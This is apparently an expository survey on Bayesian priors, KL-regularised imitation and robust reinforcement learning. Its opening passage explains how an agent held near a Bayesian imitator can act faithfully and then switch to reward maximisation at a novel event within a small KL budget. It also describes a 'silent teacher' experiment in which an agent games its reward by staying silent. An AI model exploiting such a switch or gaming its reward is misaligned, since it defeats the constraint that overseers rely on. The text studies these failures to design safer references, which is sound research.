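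A probability of one in a million sounds harmless, but an optimiser can do much more with it than match it. In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the expert and gives a program of length L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L). The agent then meets a situation E that has never occurred before. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis h about the expert. Construct h′, which behaves exactly like h until E occurs and then maximises the reward.
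2. If h′ needs 20 more bits of code than h, its prior weight is 2^(−20) times as large, or about a millionth.
3. Before E, both hypotheses predict the same actions. Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same likelihoods, so no amount of data from before E changes the ratio.
4. The same holds for every h, so at least about a millionth of the posterior weight predicts reward maximisation after E.
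5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-maximising actions at least a millionth of the probability that the optimiser gives it. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, so it is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is.

Suppose that every ordinary hypothesis gives a dangerous action a probability of 1% at each step, and that hypotheses with a total weight of 2^(−20) predict it with certainty. If the agent takes the action repeatedly, the costs are:

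| Repetition | Imitator's probability for the action | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.010 | 6.6 |
| Second | 0.010 | 6.6 |
| Third | 0.019 | 5.7 |
| Fourth | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Fifth | 0.99 | 0.01 |

All further repetitions add almost nothing to the total, which never exceeds 20 bits. The imitator updates on the agent's actions as if the expert had taken them, the same mistake that makes an imitator repeat its own errors. If its weights stayed fixed, each repetition in this example would add another 6.6 bits.

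More demonstrations barely help, because they can rule out a switch only at events that have already occurred, and some simple event is always still to come, such as the first time a step counter reaches a round number. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can imitate faithfully until such an event and save its whole KL budget for the switch.

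A penalty has the same weakness as a fixed limit. If the penalty is 0.1 per bit and the dangerous policy earns an extra 0.01 per step, the extra reward offsets the penalty for the 20-bit switch after 200 steps. Averaging the divergence over the length of an answer, as *CatalyticMLLM* does, makes the penalty for a single switch even smaller in a long answer. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would be worse, because a limit of 5% would let the agent do something disastrous 5% of the time even with a perfect imitator.

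The theorem makes strong assumptions. Its imitator is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and the agent must be able to find the dangerous policy. The figure of 20 bits is only an illustration, and amounts to less than three characters of ordinary text. Describing the real switch means specifying the event, the reward and a search for good actions, which might take thousands of bits. An agent with a large allowance per step and a long enough life could still make the switch within its total allowance.

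### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. Mixtral, an open model, played a student in a written conversation, and the agent played the teacher. A second model scored the student's replies for positivity, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral also served as the reference, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

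With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The agent also switched to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could stay silent only some of the time.

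A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget left the share of empty replies about the same with 10 nats and increased it with 20.

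The experiment supports the claim that a small initial penalty can be enough to allow a lasting change in behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the whole theorem. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximises the reward, whereas silence is simple in itself. Language models also tend to continue any pattern in their context, so the result does not show that Mixtral reasons like a Bayesian. The evidence comes from six training runs, after the experimenters discarded a seventh in which the model had learned too little.

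### An imitator that assumes the least

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a different reference policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed as an imitator in its own right. It works as follows:

1. Rank the hypotheses about the expert by posterior weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it.
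2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
3. These probabilities may sum to less than 1. With the probability left over, let the expert choose the action.

Suppose there are five actions and two equally likely hypotheses: the driver always brakes at this bend, or the driver picks an action at random. After the driver has braked four times, the random hypothesis has a weight of 0.0016. With α = 0.001, both hypotheses remain. The two hypotheses give braking probabilities of 1 and 0.2, and the imitator uses the lower one. Every other action gets zero, so the imitator asks for help 80% of the time. If the driver brakes a fifth time, the random hypothesis drops out and the imitator brakes without asking. An ordinary Bayesian average would still give every other action a small probability, which an optimiser could amplify.

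If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true expert, the true expert stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the expert would. A policy within 20 bits of this imitator is also within 20 bits of the expert, and it never does anything the expert would never do. The hypotheses that switch to reward maximisation may still be on the list, but they can no longer raise the probability of any action.

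This imitator queries an expert when its hypotheses disagree, much as some robots do when their ensembles disagree. The imitator's guarantee, unlike DAgger's, does not require episodes that restart, so it would cover a van that nobody can replace after a crash.

The price is high. The list of hypotheses has to include the expert's exact policy, and the designer has to choose α without knowing that policy's prior weight. The number of questions may also be a problem. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and w the prior weight of the true expert, the 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues proves that

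E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ A α^(−3) (24/w + 12)

Questions must therefore become rarer in the long run, but the bound does not guarantee that this happens soon. In the paper's toy example, an imitator with about half a million hypotheses recommends restaurants to three fussy clients on behalf of a travel agent. It asked for help on an average of 487 of 32,768 steps, which was about 4% of the steps that needed a recommendation, and no client left in 20 runs. The theoretical limit for the same example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The imitator used a small, exact list of hypotheses, so a neural network may not ask so few questions.

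Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. An ensemble could replace the list of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where errors could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far an agent can surpass it.

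### One probability, two prices

The posterior clone and the Bayesian imitator in the theorem both leave some probability on actions the expert never showed. Suppose there are five possible actions and the expert has taken the same one all four times it was observed. The posterior clone then tries a given unseen action on one visit in nine, and a policy that always took that action would have a divergence of 3.2 bits from the clone. After 400 such observations, the clone tries the action on one visit in 405, and the divergence rises to 8.7 bits. A plain clone never tries the action, so the divergence is infinite. Any change that lowers the divergence for exploratory actions also lowers it when an agent with a faulty reward takes the same actions.

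Much of the difference between the two results comes from their priors. Wagenmaker and colleagues' uniform prior treats every state separately, so a policy that deviated in 1,000 entirely new states would need 2.3 bits for each, or 2,300 in total. The prior over programs links all situations, so 20 bits in total are enough for all of them. A neural network also carries behaviour over from one state to another, as with the silent teacher, so designers should not rely on the number of bits per state staying constant.

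The right choice also depends on the reward and on how much harm a mistake would do. A robot arm that practises with corn can drop it many times, and the designer can easily see whether it ended up in the pot. For a van that drives alone for months on an imperfectly written reward, the pessimistic imitator would be the safer reference if anyone could build it. A designer could start from a posterior clone and still use the pessimistic imitator as the limit, but this would rule out any new action that even one plausible hypothesis about the expert excludes. The van would then have to ask the expert whenever the posterior clone would have experimented.

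## When the true environment lies outside the prior

The pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues is safe only if its hypotheses include the expert's exact policy. Every guarantee that averages over a posterior has a similar condition, because the average weights the true environment by its posterior probability. If that probability is zero, a policy could fail in the true environment without lowering the average. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had to assume a correct prior to equate return in the epistemic POMDP with return at test time, and Tamar and colleagues had to draw the training and test environments from the same prior.

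Even a small prior weight on the true environment gives some protection. If that weight is w, the Bayesian average assigns any sequence of observations at least w times its true probability. Its total prediction error, measured as a KL divergence, therefore never exceeds ln(1/w), which is 4.6 nats for a weight of 1%. This bound is infinite at w = 0, so it gives no guarantee when the prior excludes the true environment.

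### Confidence in the wrong model

Suppose the van's wheels slip on 20% of mornings, whatever its speed, but its software considers only two hypotheses, 10% and 40%, with equal weight at the start. Driving fast is worthwhile only if the probability of a slip is below 15%. If slips occur at exactly their true rate, the posterior develops as follows:

| Mornings observed | Weight on the 10% hypothesis | Predicted slip probability | Standard deviation | Choice |
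|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Slow |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.13 | Slow |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.08 | Fast |
| 100 | 0.991 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Fast |
| 200 | 0.9999 | 0.10 | 0.003 | Fast |

The van starts with the right choice, more or less by luck, but the data lead it to the wrong one. Over 200 mornings, its uncertainty falls by a factor of more than 50 while its prediction error doubles from 5 percentage points to 10. A van that called its dispatcher whenever uncertainty was high would call in the first weeks and then stop.

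The posterior moves towards the hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence from the truth. Here that is the 10% hypothesis, at 0.044 nats per morning against 0.092 for the 40% hypothesis. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the hypothesis closest in KL divergence as its target when analysing models that cannot represent the true dynamics. But the hypothesis that predicts best may not lead to the best decision. The 40% hypothesis is further from the truth, yet a van using it would have made the better decision and kept driving slowly.

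Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, so a separate check against the data is needed to detect that all of them fit badly. For example, the hypothesis that the wheels slip on 10% of mornings might hold 99% of the posterior. If it were true, 20 or more slips in 100 mornings would happen about once in 500 such periods, so a designer who observes that many should doubt it despite its high posterior probability.

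### Wrong weights, missing hypotheses and later changes

A prior can fail in three ways, which differ in what further data can do.

| Failure | What the software assumes | What happens | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 99% on a slip rate of 10%, 1% on 20% | The rate is 20% | The two hypotheses draw level after about 100 mornings |
| Missing truth | Half on 10%, half on 40% | The rate is 20% | The belief settles on 10% and stays there |
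| Later change | A fixed rate, either 10% or 40% | 10% for 200 mornings, then 40% | The hypotheses draw level about 145 mornings after the change |

With wrong weights, the delay depends on how confident the prior was. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) considers a prior that puts 1 − ε on a wrong option and divides the rest equally among K − 1 others, including the right one. The evidence then has to overcome prior log-odds of

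L₀ = ln((1 − ε)(K − 1)/ε)

For two options and ε = 0.01, this is again 4.6 nats. The paper's running example is dosing the chemotherapy drug 5-FU. A model fitted to the general population, with no input for DPD enzyme deficiency, is wrong for a patient with that deficiency. Such a patient may not be able to tolerate the doses needed to discover the error.

A learner can still choose well when its prior excludes the true environment, as long as the error does not change which action looks best. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) simulates a learner choosing between arm 1, whose true mean reward is 0.6, and arm 2, whose mean is 0.5. The learner has 500 earlier observations of each arm from a related problem and wrongly assumes that arm 1's mean has risen by at most 0.05 since then. When the earlier mean is 0.49, the learner caps arm 1's mean at 0.54, which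 is still above 0.5, and its total loss grows only logarithmically. When the earlier mean is 0.40, the cap is 0.45, so the learner pulls arm 2 in almost every round and loses an average of 0.1 each time.

The later change takes longer to detect when the record at the old rate is longer. After 1,000 mornings at 10% instead of 200, the van would need about 730 mornings at the new rate before its software gave both rates equal weight. Including change among the hypotheses fixes this. If the software allows a 1% chance each morning that the rate has switched, the weight on the new rate never falls much below 1%, and about 15 mornings are enough. Past data cannot rule out such a switch, just as they could not rule out the Bayesian imitator's hypotheses in which behaviour changes at a novel event.

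If the prior might exclude the true environment, a designer can add a vague hypothesis broad enough to include it. The truth then has too little weight instead of none, and data can correct that. Suppose the software gives 1% of its prior to "some other slip rate, anywhere from 0 to 100%". That hypothesis has 14% of the posterior after 100 mornings and 91% after 200, by which time the van is driving slowly again. This is easy for one unknown number, but nobody can write down a comparable hypothesis that covers every way a road, a camera and a gearbox might behave.

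### The cost of a slightly wrong prior

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, limit the loss when the prior is close to the truth. They compare an algorithm that uses the true prior with the same algorithm using a different one. Over H steps, the expected total rewards differ by at most

2 n H² ε B

ε is the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. B is the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of two actions, and n measures how sensitive the algorithm's choices are to changes in its posterior, with n = 1 for Thompson sampling. One factor of H is there because the two runs can diverge at any step, and the other because a divergence can affect the reward at every step.

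With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the limit on Thompson sampling's loss is 2 out of a possible 10 over ten steps. Over 50 steps it is 50 out of a possible 50, so it guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about nH²ε/2, so any general limit must grow with the square of the horizon. The theorem extends to problems with hidden states, such as a road surface the van cannot observe.

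The theorem holds even if the assumed prior omits some environments. If 1% of mornings are icy and the prior leaves ice out, ε can still be 0.01. But the limit applies to the average over all mornings, so the van may do as badly as possible on the icy ones. If it moves to a district where every morning is icy, ε rises to 1.

The algorithm also has to be stable. The theorem excludes, for example, a rule that always pulls an arm if the prior gives any probability to a world where that arm is best. It covers planners that look ahead, but only with a large n. In one of the paper's simulations, a two-stage planner with 20 actions and ten samples per stage has n = 4,600, so for a ten-step task the bound is informative only if ε is below one in 92,000. Despite this weak guarantee, the planner did much better than Thompson sampling when the prior was correct, because it pulled arms that yield little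 reward but reveal which task it faces.

For very long tasks, giving the true environment even a tiny weight in the prior is usually enough, an argument known as the "grain of truth". A van's trip across a hill is too short for this, but the van may be able to learn the prior from many earlier trips. Learning the prior corrects its weights, provided that future trips come from the same distribution as past ones. In the cases Simchowitz and colleagues analyse, halving the error ε in the learned prior takes about four times as many episodes.

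### Planning for the least favourable prior

When the weights are in doubt, a designer can look for a policy that does well under any weights. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, set this up as a game in which the agent picks a policy and nature picks a prior β, neither seeing the other's choice. If nature simply tried to lower the return, it could pick a world in which every reward is zero. They therefore let it maximise regret, the average gap between the best possible return in each environment M and the agent's return there, J_M(π):

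L(π, β) = Σ_M β(M) [ max_{π′} J_M(π′) − J_M(π) ]

On the frosty road, fast driving earned 10 on a dry surface and −4 on ice, slow driving earned 5 on either, and a brake test lowered the reward by 0.5. The regrets are:

| Policy | Dry road | Icy road | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Fast on a random 36% of mornings | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Brake test, then choose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

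The test limits regret to 0.5 whatever the probability of ice. Planning for the lowest return had ruled it out, but regret also includes what the van would lose by driving slowly on a dry road.

Without the test, the least favourable prior makes ice 36% likely, at which point fast and slow driving have the same average regret. Both are then best responses to that prior, but neither is the minimax policy, which has to mix them. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that, in general, finding the worst prior and optimising for it is not enough to guarantee a minimax policy.

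The minimax game provably has a solution when the set of MDPs is finite, the horizon is fixed and the reward function is known. In experiments with five sets of 16 small random MDPs, the minimax policy had clearly lower worst-case regret than the policy optimal for a uniform prior. For an infinite family of MDPs with five states and two actions, the solution could only be approximated, but the approximate minimax policy was still the most robust overall across six test priors.

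In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) apply the idea to an agent that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They train the agent on the least favourable mixture of a set of training partners, then test it with new ones, including in a cooking game. It was more robust than agents trained by self-play or on a uniform mixture. This is evidence of transfer to new partners, but the minimax guarantee covers only mixtures of the training scenarios.

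Minimax-Bayes thus handles wrong prior weights but not environments missing from the prior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, contrasts Bayes-optimal agents, which need a known prior, with regret-minimising agents, which don't. Regret-minimising agents still need a list of environments, however. If gravel is not on the list and feels like a dry road in the brake test, the van's regret on gravel could be far above 0.5.

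Widening the list or the ambiguity set also has limits. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies planners that guard against all transition probabilities within a KL divergence δ of an estimate. Once δ reaches ln(1/p), where p is the smallest positive probability in the estimate, the worst case puts all the probability on the worst next state with positive probability in the estimate. If fast driving has an estimated 5% chance of ending in the ditch, a δ of 3.0 makes the planner treat the ditch as certain. Yet the set still excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability in the estimate, because the KL divergence would be infinite. A very wide set can therefore make the planner too cautious about the outcomes in the estimate without protecting it against any others.

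### Sets in place of single probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents that cannot describe their environment completely. Its hypotheses may leave parts of the environment open. In the simplest version, a hypothesis h gives each action a a convex set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and the agent values the action by the lowest expected reward in that set:

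v_h(a) = min_{P ∈ h(a)} E_P[r]

The van could replace its slip rates of 10% and 40% with the ranges 5–25% and 30–50%. The lower range then includes the true rate of 20%, and the rate can vary within that range from day to day. Once the evidence favours that range, the van plans for its highest rate, 25%, and correctly drives slowly. But it would also plan for 25% if the true rate were always 6%, and so drive more slowly than necessary.

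Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, suggest that a self-driving car could model other vehicles as partly predictable and leave the habits of individual drivers unspecified. They prove that in a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of length H, regret over T episodes grows no faster than H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. They measure regret against the best reward the agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis, which is a lower standard than the best reward it could have earned in the actual environment.

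The assumption is weaker, but the true environment must still be consistent with one of the hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also computationally inefficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found an efficient learner for a special case with linear rewards and constraints, and showed that several small generalisations of that case are NP-hard.

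Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In one experiment, arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. The Bayesian agents it beat had put their entire prior on one corner of the permitted region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2, so the result shows mainly that an extreme prior is dangerous.

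Another experiment is more informative. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "safe" world that is all. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The reported regrets fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of this catastrophe at each pull of the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent kept ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but none for whether the world was safe. The Bayesian agents in this table chose the arm with the highest expected reward:

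| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 609.6 | 65.0% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The badly mistaken Bayesian agent kept pulling the trapped arm, and Thompson sampling barely helped (median regret 595.2). Learning came too late because the clearest evidence of a trap is the catastrophe itself. The ranking reversed in mostly safe worlds, where the infra-Bayesian agent almost always pulled the worse arm and had about 100 times the Bayesian agent's median regret.

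Both agents had the risky world among their hypotheses, so the experiment tests the effect of wrong prior weights, not of a missing environment. The Bayesian agent could also have been cautious with a much less accurate prior than 99%. Over 100 pulls, avoiding the higher-reward arm loses 40 in a safe world and saves 960 in a risky one, so caution gives a higher mean return whenever the probability of the risky world is above 4%. A designer who thought a trap was merely possible, and gave it 5%, would have had nearly the same protection.

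The third experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose optimally, but it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

These environments have a handful of actions and no changing state, and the designers listed the dangers by hand. The experiments show that the decision rule works as intended, but not how a robot with a camera would obtain sets wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough to let it move. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states, large hypothesis classes and neural networks to future work.

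### A randomised simulator as a prior

Roboticists more often widen the prior by domain randomisation. At the start of every training episode, they sample the simulator's friction, masses, lighting or sensor noise from a distribution that acts as a prior over environments. Training a policy to maximise average return then optimises it for that prior, even if the method isn't called Bayesian.

Widening the range can just make a policy without memory more cautious. If the simulator draws the slip rate uniformly between 0 and 20%, the mean is 10% and the van learns to drive fast. With a range of 0 to 60%, the mean is 30% and the van drives slowly everywhere, even on roads where it almost never slips. A policy with memory can do better by inferring the rate during the trip, so randomisation and adaptation work best together.

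A wider prior also spreads training more thinly. Doubling the range of each of ten independent parameters leaves one episode in 1,024 inside the original ranges. Designers can counter this by choosing training environments for their difficulty, but choosing the roads with the lowest return would select sheer ice, on which no policy can drive. Villin and colleagues cite earlier work that avoids such unsolvable environments by using regret, which is zero when every policy does equally badly.

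The evidence supports widening the range of training environments as far as the simulator allows. In the cart-and-pole experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on thousands of environments from a narrow range was no better than training on 16 from a wide one. Dong and colleagues similarly widened the training data for a real robot by adding altered viewpoints, which reduced interventions on unfamiliar stairs from eight to one. But Shakerimov and colleagues' simulator had no parameter for the extra weight on their real pendulum, so no range for the existing parameters would have included it. Appel and Kosoy object to robust training in general on the same grounds, because it assumes that a sufficiently accurate simulation exists.

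### What no learner can avoid assuming

Non-Bayesian methods have this problem too. Suppose two worlds are identical in everything the van has observed and differ only in whether the next road is dry or icy. If the van can't test the surface, then given the regrets above, every policy loses at least 3.2 on average in at least one of the two worlds. This holds whether the policy comes from a Bayesian planner, PPO, behavioural cloning or a human driver. Doubling the regrets would double this minimum loss.

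Learning theorists have tried to avoid assumptions about the environment by requiring only that the learner match the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning this usually requires far too much data. The methods that offer protection make other assumptions. *Learning When to Stop* needs recordings from the changed environment, and ConformalDAgger needs an expert who keeps answering queries.

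A policy trained on 200 game levels relies on new levels resembling them, but this assumption is implicit in the architecture, the training data and the optimiser, so nobody can read it. A prior over road surfaces, by contrast, explicitly lists the possible surfaces and their probabilities. Before the van leaves the depot, a designer can sample a thousand roads from the prior, see whether any have black ice, and calculate how probable ice would have to be to change the van's speed. After the drive, the designer can check whether the logs are plausible under the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

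Much of this advantage disappears when the prior is a default Gaussian over a neural network's weights. Under that prior, the network responds at random when pixels that were always black in training light up, which nobody who chose the prior intended or could have seen from the formula. The argument for stating one's assumptions is therefore a reason to place priors on things a designer understands, such as grip, load and sensor faults, even if a neural network then learns the policy.
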